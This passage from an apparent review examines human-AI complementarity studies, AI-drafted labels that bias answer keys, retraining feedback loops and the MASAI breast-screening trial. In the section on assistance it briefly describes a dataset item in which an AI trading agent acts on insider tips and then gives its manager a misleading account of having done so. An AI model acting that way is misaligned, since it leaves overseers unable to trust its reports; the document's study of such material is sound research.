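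The choice of threshold also favours routing. The researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the most accurate thresholds on the same 1,918 sentences they then scored. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of the data, and the reported p-value for the gain doesn't account for that. The researchers list the lack of a separate set of sentences as a key limitation.

Two results suggest that the gain is not simply an accident of this choice. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 still worked in the third round, when people supplied new answers. But the third round used the same sentences and the same AI answers. If the AI happened to do unusually badly on the sentences just below the threshold, that luck would have contributed to the gain in the third round too. Choosing the threshold on half of the sentences and scoring the other half would have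 been a better test.

The answer key came from people trained in fact-checking. Three of them labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was used. Different people wrote the examples used to train the AI, so the AI is less likely to have learned the key's mistakes. The researchers dropped every sentence that any of the three thought did not need checking. They reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them "very accurate", but gave no error rate.

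The answer key marked each sentence as either accurate or inaccurate, with no category for contested statements. When a participant answered "disputed" or "unsupported", the researchers counted it as "inaccurate". A careful rater who found conflicting evidence could therefore lose a point.

Wrong labels probably matter most on the 280 routed sentences, which are likely to be hard for trained raters too. If the key and the ordinary raters make the same mistake on a sentence and the AI gets it right, correcting the label would take one correct answer from the raters and give one to the AI. Fifteen such corrections, about 5% of the routed sentences, would erase the original 30-sentence gain. Mistakes shared by the key and the AI would have the opposite effect and hide part of a real gain. There is no evidence of either, but measuring a gain this small requires a very accurate key.

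### Opportunity and risk

Jain then led a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Only some of the datasets involve facts. In others, the task was to judge whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. The researchers compared people with two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

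The study measures how much people and an AI could gain from each other with two quantities. Opportunity is the share of items on which the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong. Risk is the share on which the human answer is wrong and the AI's is right. With Sonnet and unaided people, the items divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
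| Human wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI's accuracy is 49.8% plus the risk, or 65.3%. Human accuracy is 49.8% plus the opportunity, or 62.5%. A perfect router would always choose the right answer when either side had it, so it would score 49.8% plus both quantities, or 78.0%. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore:

gain = (opportunity + risk) − the larger of the two = the smaller of the two

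Here the gain is 12.7 points. A router can improve on the AI only if people are sometimes right when the AI is wrong; otherwise the opportunity is zero. If people were never wrong when the AI was right, the risk would be zero, and always choosing the human answer would be the best possible routing.

A less accurate partner can be more useful if it makes different mistakes. On the items set aside for testing, a perfect router between the two AI models would score 74.9%, while one between people and either model would score 78% or 79%. However, the researchers chose datasets on which a screening AI scored below 70%, so that people would have something to add. The potential gain from combining people with AI may be smaller in ordinary review work.

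Real routers captured very little of it. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and human-AI pairing, and for each one reported the routing rule that did best on the test items. This method favors routing, but the average result was still 0.3 points below the better single source.

One reason is that the confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. When one of Sonnet's right answers was paired with one of its wrong ones, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The equivalent figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%. On unsafe robot tasks, people were right in 39 cases where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A router that relied on Sonnet's agreement with itself kept the AI's answer in all 39.

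### Help that removes useful disagreement

The same study tested two forms of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

With Sonnet's suggestions, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7.1%. People had become less useful as a check on the AI, and comparing overall accuracy alone would not have shown this. Gemini's help had a similar effect, with human accuracy on the items it got wrong falling from 36.2% to 21.8%.

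In one case, an AI agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager that the tips were among the information it had used, but that it had not acted on them directly. The reference label was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. When Sonnet offered both answers with reasons for each, all three assisted raters chose "deceptive". The message is ambiguous, so their reading could be reasonable, but the study counts all three answers as wrong.

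These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. The groups took part in separate studies, and it is unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned people to them at random. The assistants also could not search the web, while the AI models that the researchers scored could do so on the two factual datasets. On FACTS, one of those datasets, human accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. The drop might have been smaller if Sonnet had been able to search the web.

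Shi and colleagues also describe an error they caught before publication. Their first analysis included extra answers from unaided people, collected before the rating platform existed. On FACTS, this gave the unaided group about seven votes per question and the assisted groups about three. The larger panel made the unaided group look better, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. A fair comparison of majority votes needs panels of equal size.

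### How much wrong labels could explain

The study accepted datasets with up to 10% of their labels wrong. That maximum error rate is close to the size of the opportunity, but the opportunity may still be mostly real.

When a person and an AI give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be right, whatever the label says. A wrong label does not create the disagreement. It gives the point to the wrong side, which turns a risk item into an apparent opportunity or the reverse. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random:

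measured opportunity = 0.9 × true opportunity + 0.1 × true risk

Solving this together with the matching equation for risk gives a true opportunity of about 12.4% and a true risk of about 15.8%. Random errors would add about 1.6 points of false opportunity but hide about 1.2 points of real opportunity, so they would explain almost none of the measured 12.7%.

The result is very different if people share the key's mistakes. In the worst case, every wrong label falls on an item where people made the same mistake as the key and the AI was right. Label errors would then account for 10 of the 12.7 points, and the true gain from a perfect router would be only 2.7 points. If half of the wrong labels were of this kind, they would account for five points.

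Nobody knows where between these extremes the study falls. The 90% figure is a minimum, so the labels may be better than that. On questions with many possible answers, a random wrong label will usually match neither the person's answer nor the AI's, which makes the opportunity look smaller than it is. But when people wrote the labels, other people may well make the same mistakes.

Some labels are open to dispute. One label marks a robot's refusal to slice a potato without guidance as correct, and the researchers call that label debatable. For the 800 items about chatbot replies, the reply an earlier participant preferred counts as correct, but the raters did not see all of the conversation that participant had seen. If experts relabeled a random sample of the opportunity and risk items without knowing which answer came from the AI, their labels would show how much of the opportunity is real.

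### Thresholds tested on new people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) avoided one weakness of the DeepMind study by choosing their thresholds in one experiment and testing them in another. They used true and false statements that annotators had written and checked using Wikipedia. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its output so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

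In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could also search the web. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, better than the AI could do by guessing. When it was below 33% or above 69%, the AI alone was more accurate than people who could see its estimate. The best policy was therefore to let people decide when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, and let the AI decide otherwise.

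The second stage tested this policy and several alternatives on about 2,000 new people.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, unaided people decide the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people who see its probability decide the rest | 74.9% |

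Routing with the AI's probability shown beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, about the same as the first gain in the DeepMind study. Here the researchers had fixed the thresholds in advance. Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful statements added only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. A probability near 50% gives them little information. All of these scores are modest, since someone who answered "true" every time would have been right on 65.4% of the statements.

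People in this experiment relied on the AI too little, mainly when it was confident, and would have scored higher by copying it. They were too sure of their own judgement, as 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. The DeepMind researchers instead found over-reliance, but on sentences where the AI was unsure and turned out to be wrong. People who don't adjust enough for how confident the AI is could make both mistakes.

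The labels were imperfect here too. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with three labels and could not settle another three. GPT-4o had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training. If a Wikipedia page was wrong, the AI and the answer key could share the mistake, and someone who found the truth elsewhere would be marked wrong.

The value of routing also depends on how good the AI is. The researchers used people's responses to GPT-4o's probabilities to estimate, without a new experiment, what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This suggests that the gain at DeepMind, which also came from an older model, may be smaller with current ones.

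### Why no fixed rule is always safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that calibrated probabilities are not enough to solve the routing problem. Even if a person and an AI both know how reliable their own judgements are, following whichever is more confident, or averaging the two, is not always safe, and neither is any other rule of this kind.

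Their theorem covers rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no answer and use no other information. If such a rule is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the worst forecaster in every possible situation, it must essentially always follow the same forecaster. The main exception is that it can switch to another forecaster who says 0% or 100%, because a calibrated forecaster is never wrong when completely certain.

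An invented set of 18 statements shows how combining can fail. The percentages are each side's probability that a statement is true.

| Statements | Person | AI | Answer if they average, or follow the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false | 33% | 75% | True (wrong) |
| 2 false | 75% | 33% | True (wrong) |
| 1 true | 33% | 100% | True |
| 1 true | 100% | 33% | True |
| 6 true | 75% | 100% | True |
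| 6 true | 100% | 75% | True |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person gives three statements a 33% chance of being true, and one of them is. The person gives eight others a 75% chance, and six of them are true. The same holds for the AI. Each makes three mistakes alone, but their combined answers contain four.

The first two rows show the problem. When one side gives a statement a 75% chance of being true, the statement is true three times out of four on average. But whenever the other side gives that same statement 33%, it is false. Calibration is measured for each side separately, so it doesn't show how often a statement is true when the two sides disagree. Someone with records of past cases could find this pattern and answer all 18 correctly.

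The theorem rules out a guarantee for combined judgements unless there is more information, such as evidence that the two sides err independently or data on how their answers and the truth vary together. It does not imply that combining usually fails. The theorem applies when the score counts right and wrong answers. If the score is instead the squared distance between a probability and the truth, averaging is never worse than the worse forecaster.

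The DeepMind threshold and the Wikipedia thresholds both came from data on people, the AI and the reference labels together. The theorem requires this kind of data, but it has to come from cases like the ones where reviewers will use the rule.

### Why the two main studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared routing with different baselines. In the DeepMind study, the AI was more accurate than people overall, so routing only had to improve on the AI. The later study compared each result with the better source on that dataset. On the robot tasks, unaided people scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%. Routing raised Sonnet's score to 79.3%, but this counts as a loss of more than five points because people alone did better. When the test items from all eight datasets are pooled, the best routing rule for Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

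The tasks also differed. The DeepMind team fitted one threshold to one task, and used an AI whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on that task. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to several tasks at once and applied them to all eight datasets, including two not used in the fitting. The same confidence score can indicate different levels of accuracy on factual questions and on deception, where an AI may be consistently wrong.

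On FACTS, the dataset closest to the DeepMind task, the results look more alike. Sonnet was right on 81.2% of the test questions and unaided people on 80.4%. All three routing rules improved on Sonnet, by 3.8 to 5.0 points, and the best reached 86.2%. Gemini alone was right on 89.2%, and the best rule added only 0.4 points. These results suggest that routing can work for factual questions when the AI is not much better than people, although the dataset has only 240 test questions and people had to answer them instead of judging finished sentences.

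The findings about assistance conflict less than they appear to. In the DeepMind study, the help that worked showed people evidence and withheld the AI's answer. Both forms of help in the later study showed people AI-written answers, and in the DeepMind study, too, showing the AI's verdict did not produce a significant improvement. Nobody has tested evidence-only help on the later study's eight datasets.

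## Experiments in which AI suggestions change the labels

Answer keys take a lot of work to produce, so many projects have an AI draft the labels and people correct them. In *GAIDA* (2026), a study of scanned documents such as receipts, reviewing imperfect drafts took much less time than labelling from scratch. But if reviewers let some of the AI's mistakes through, those mistakes end up in the key, and testing the same AI against that key is circular. Several experiments have measured how much AI drafts can change the labels and scores.

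### Suggested themes for conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about community support and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, and annotators chose the ones that applied to each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the answer key included a theme if at least three of them chose it.

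A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen. One saw them as a list headed "Suggested tags", one saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one saw GPT-4's answers already highlighted in the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's themes the annotators also chose, with ranges covering the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Share of GPT-4's themes chosen by | No suggestions | With suggestions |
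|---|---|---|
| At least three of five annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better. They did not fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often than the control group, so they were probably still reading.

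The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a list. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead. The effect varied widely between themes. GPT-4's F1 stayed at 0.81 for talk about life after the pandemic, but rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for health education by community organisations.

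Such a shift can change the conclusions people draw from the labels. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in only four excerpts, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's list, annotators found it in 19 excerpts, and it tied for second with wanting to get back to normal. A health department might publish more statistics after seeing the second result, but probably not after seeing the first.

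The F1 scores for this theme, 0.36 and 0.81, indicate that most of the extra labels came from GPT-4. The scores fit the counts only if GPT-4 assigned the theme to 18 excerpts, including all four that the control group chose, and the assisted annotators agreed with it on 15 of them. So the majority adopted at least 11 of the 14 labels that GPT-4 added.

### When agreement stops indicating reliability

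Agreement among annotators is a useful sign of reliability when they judge separately. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. But when all five annotators see the same AI suggestion, they may agree because of it.

Suppose each of five annotators has a 40% chance of choosing a certain theme without help. A majority will choose it 32% of the time, and all five will choose it 1% of the time. Now suppose an AI suggests that theme, and each annotator copies the suggestion half the time and otherwise decides as before. Each annotator's chance of choosing the theme rises to 70%, the majority's to 84%, and the chance that all five choose it to 17%. These figures are the same whether the suggestion is right or wrong. A majority vote normally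 cancels out individual mistakes, but here it amplifies the suggestion's effect because all five annotators saw the same one.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that studies reporting good quality from AI-drafted labels often measured quality by agreement. They warn that agreement can overstate quality when the annotators saw the same drafts.

### Did the suggestions correct a careless crowd?

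Another possible explanation for the higher F1 is that GPT-4's suggestions helped annotators notice themes that the control group overlooked. Choosing among 20 themes is hard for people with little training, and Schroeder and colleagues found only low to medium agreement when annotators worked alone. If so, the assisted labels would be the better answer key, and 0.79 would be closer to GPT-4's real performance than 0.47.

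Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, which was higher than either model's agreement with the unaided crowd. Both models may have correctly identified themes that people missed, but they may also have made the same mistakes.

People do miss labels. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) revised labels at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators had marked what short sentences imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Judged against the revised labels, the original annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they applied a label, for eight of the nine labels. But they had often missed around half of the sentences to which a label applied. The researchers had selected many of the sentences because an AI disagreed with the old labels, and they had changed the guidelines, so the usual rate of missed labels is probably lower.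 Still, if the New York crowd missed themes anywhere near as often, many of GPT-4's additions could be correct.

However, carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed. Some texts support more than one reading, and an annotator who switches to GPT-4's reading of such a text has not corrected a mistake. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when its answers were already highlighted, although highlighting gave people no new reason to think an answer was right.

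The suggestions moved the labels towards GPT-4's, but the experiment cannot show whether this made them better or worse, because nobody had a trusted label for the excerpts. One way to find out would be to have experts choose between the control group's labels and the assisted group's without knowing which were which. Another would be to randomly replace some of GPT-4's suggestions with plausible themes it had not chosen. Annotators who accepted 80% of the real suggestions and 75% of the replacements would mostly be deferring, while annotators who accepted 80% and 15% would mostly be using their own judgement. The control group's answers would show how often people choose the replacement themes when nobody suggests them.

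### Blind judges and planted mistakes

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), an older experiment that had blind judges, studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained students at MIT took different roles for each of 360 sentences. One analysed the sentence from scratch, and a second checked that analysis. A third and a fourth each corrected the output of a different parser. The checked analysis and the two corrected outputs gave three answer keys, and the researchers scored both parsers against each key. Scores are the percentage of words that the parser connected correctly to the rest of the sentence.

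| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, checked by a person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key. When a person made the key by correcting one parser's output, that parser scored about four points higher than the other. Someone who used only one of these corrected keys would have wrongly concluded that one parser was better. Each parser also scored higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, so a key made by correcting one parser's output can also raise the score of another parser that makes similar mistakes.

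The fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Correcting a parser's output therefore produced somewhat worse labels than starting from scratch.

Most of the harm came from answers that only one parser had given. When a reviewer had approved such an answer, the judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time, compared with only 52% to 58% when both parsers had given the same answer. If vaccine themes work like grammar, which is far from certain, the themes that both GPT-4 and Llama chose may often be right, and those that only one chose deserve more suspicion.

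Some projects now keep only the labels that several models agree on. *NightIQA* (2026), a benchmark of night-time photo quality, uses four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and starts from labels that at least three of them gave. People then check and correct these labels. Berzak and colleagues' results suggest that this process removes the worst suggestions, but AI models in general may still score higher than they would against labels that people wrote from scratch.

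Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Experts had already established the right figures, and the researchers had planted the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Moderators who check an AI's reading of a policy face mistakes more like that last kind. Everyone in the experiment saw suggested figures, so it does not show whether people would have done better without them.

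### Experts, pay and extra work

A small study gives little reason to expect experts to resist the suggestions better than crowdworkers, though Schroeder and colleagues suggest they might. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen. Seeing the labels raised average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, from 0.44 to 0.72, with increases for every expert and in every interview. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44% to 71%.

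Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them (excluding one expert who was interrupted). The study, with four people and four interviews, was too small to show how large the effect usually is. It also had no blind judges, so the experts may have been correcting their own omissions.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found student annotators more resistant to suggestions. Students in two groups accepted around 70% of the suggestions throughout the work and corrected many of the others. They did not become steadily more trusting, but the stable rate doesn't rule out that they accepted too many suggestions from the start.

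Paying people for accuracy does not seem to solve the problem, at least when the bonus is small. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to enter a correction for each AI figure they rejected made fewer rejections, of both wrong and right figures. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took.

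People sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they missed fewer of its mistakes, although they also rejected more of its right answers. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

Another option is to pay reviewers for each mistake they fix. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes such a scheme for video captions. Reviewers receive base pay if they find nothing wrong, a bonus for fixing an error and a penalty for a bad correction. Without the penalty, the bonus would encourage reviewers to change captions that were already right.

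None of these experiments tested suggestions from a 2026 model. A current model would probably agree with unaided people more often than GPT-4 did, which would leave less room for its score to rise. But people might accept more of its mistakes, since they are likely to be harder to spot.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the annotator has recorded their own. Gao and colleagues did this at Duolingo, citing Choi's and Schroeder's experiments as the reason. One trained annotator per language labelled the sentences. A senior expert then checked a random selection and some of the cases where the annotator and an AI disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

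The AI still influenced these labels in other ways. GPT-4o had helped draft the guidelines by summarising patterns in earlier labels, so annotators may have applied some of its ideas before they saw any of its answers. The expert's review of disagreements could only move labels towards the AI's answers, although the random checks reduce this problem. With one annotator per language, the team could not measure how often annotators would have agreed with each other.

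*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure with 599 people, who judged whether AI assistants had leaked private information. Each person compared two messages, recorded their answers and wrote an explanation. They saw an AI-written summary only after finishing these steps, and could then revise their answers. The summary listed the information in each message without judging whether it was private. This can help people notice details they overlooked without giving them a conclusion.

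The main drawback of hiding the AI's labels is that annotation takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an AI's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When the researchers hid the AI's labels, the work took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly. The team therefore went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. At that rate, the time needed to review 1,000 labels would produce about 670 independent ones. The small fall in agreement suggests that the AI's labels influenced these annotators less than they influenced Schroeder's, but two people and 40 texts are not enough to be confident. A project without the time or money to label everything independently could do so only for the cases it will use to test its models.

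### Reviewed labels as next year's data

Suppose a company tests GPT-4 this year against labels that people made unaided, and next year against labels that people made with GPT-4's help. On the New York conversations, GPT-4's F1 would rise from 0.47 to 0.79 even though the model hadn't changed. A new model that was equally good but made different mistakes would probably score lower on the second test, as the rival parsers did.

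In some evaluations, people have no part in making the answer key. Tamber and colleagues also tested models on CIMemories, a benchmark of whether AI assistants reveal private details. GPT-5.5 labelled which details were private, and was then scored against those labels along with other models. It had the lowest rate of privacy violations, at 2.6%, but it shared only 46.3% of the relevant details it had marked as acceptable to share, slightly fewer than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. So a model that makes the answer key doesn't necessarily score best on every measure. Tamber and colleagues took the odd result as a reason to doubt the labels.

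The errors can also grow if developers train models on the affected labels. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Their model predicted which patients would die. If doctors believe a wrong prediction of death, they may replace treatment with palliative care. The patient may then die, and the prediction will look correct. The researchers therefore changed the label to "died" after such false alarms and retrained the model on the new records.

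When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false positive rate rose with each update. A common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk stayed about the same, so anyone watching only that measure would have missed the problem. With one type of model, a version that the researchers never updated did better than one they retrained on the affected records. The model worsened more slowly when doctors followed it only some of the time.

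The researchers' follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), warns that such a model can seem stable, or even seem to improve, when hospitals score it against the records it has influenced. A silent trial, in which doctors cannot see the model's predictions, would not reveal the loop either, because the predictions cannot affect anyone's care. Most of the simulations assume the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the label. This is unlikely at any hospital, so the simulations are better evidence of how the loop works than of how fast it would develop in practice.

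If the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises significantly after doctors start using it, Adam and colleagues' 2020 paper proposes treating the rise as a warning sign. A hospital might otherwise welcome it as an improvement. In their simulation, the remedy that worked best was to exclude from the new training data every case the model had flagged. This discards many correct labels, and the researchers caution that how well it works depends on the data.

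Fresh human labels also limit the damage. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models that train on a mixture of m new human labels and k of their own labels in each round. If one round of training adds at most δ of bias, such as a gender skew in image tags, the total increase is at most:

δ × (m + k) / m

With 200 human labels and 800 model labels per round, the limit is five times δ. The formula assumes that the model has not influenced the people who give the human labels. If reviewers gave half of the 200 labels by accepting the model's answers without judging them independently, only 100 count as human and the limit doubles to ten times δ.

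## Breast screening trials that wait for the outcome

In breast screening, researchers can check mammogram readings against later cancer diagnoses, which the AI under test does not fully determine. If radiologists miss a cancer, it may grow until the woman notices a lump, and a cancer registry will record the diagnosis whatever score the AI gave her mammogram. Screening programmes also examine very large numbers of women in the same way, so researchers can choose at random which women's mammograms radiologists read with AI and follow both groups for years.

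The earliest labels are less independent of the readers' decisions. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. Only recalled women can go on to have a biopsy, so verification is selective, and an AI that changes who is recalled also changes which cancers doctors find.

Testing an AI on old mammograms has the same problem. If the AI flags a mammogram from 2015 that both radiologists passed, nobody did a biopsy at the time, so the flag counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appeared later. Researchers differ in how long they look for later cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review, covers six studies that reported such error rates. Two counted only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, while four also counted cancers found in the following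 12 or 24 months.

Which cancers a study counts can decide whether an AI seems to have improved. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For cancers that came to light between screenings, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0% respectively. By this measure, the AI had improved at recognising the cancers radiologists already found, but not the ones they missed.

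### When finding more cancers is not a gain

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screening that did not detect it. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so a programme that works better should have fewer of them. The detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, is less informative because it can rise without any benefit to the women.

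Suppose radiologists screen 100,000 women and find 500 cancers, and another 200 are diagnosed before the next round (interval cancers). In a similar group, radiologists with AI find 600. Whether that is an improvement depends on what would have happened to the extra 100 cancers if screening had missed them. Sensitivity in the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers.

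| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| With AI, if the extra 100 would have surfaced before the next round | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| With AI, if the next round would have found them | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| With AI, if they would never have caused harm | 600 | 200 | 75% |

The detection rate rises from 5 to 6 per 1,000 in every row. In the last row, the AI has led to 100 unnecessary cancer diagnoses, yet sensitivity has still gone up. These diagnoses are overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. A more accurate answer key would not reveal them, because the pathologist who examines the tissue is right to call it cancer.

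The interval-cancer rate has weaknesses too. It misses any benefit from finding a cancer one screening round earlier, when it may be easier to treat. It also includes cancers that were not reading mistakes. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. When radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms, they found no sign of cancer in 82 of the cases. Better reading would therefore have prevented at most about a third of these interval cancers, unless an AI can see signs that radiologists cannot.

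An AI can also flag a cancer that nobody then finds. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's mammography AI flagged 25% of interval cancers in old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). For those cancers to be found in practice, radiologists would have had to accept the flags, and further tests would have had to locate the tumours.

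### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a computer assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the radiographer nor the woman could influence the assignment. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, 127 opted out.

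In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without marks and then with marks on the suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

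The radiologists knew which group they were reading, which could have affected how carefully they looked. Each radiologist rolled a die before every session so that they could not choose the group themselves, with 1 to 3 for the control group and 4 to 6 for the AI group.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what radiologists found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers. The table gives their results. The false alarms and the numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published figures.

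| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed.

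The interval-cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial's main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading time AI might save.

The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed. The result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. At the unfavourable end, screening 100,000 women with AI would lead to about 32 additional interval cancers. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

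The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. The AI group had 38 at stage T2 or above, compared with 48 in the control group. It also had fewer cancers of types other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive.

### How many of the extra cancers mattered?

Sensitivity in MASAI rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant. Most of the gain came from the extra detections. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

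Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Chance affects both numbers, so the difference of 65 is imprecise. It probably includes cancers that the next screening would have caught and may include some that would never have caused harm.

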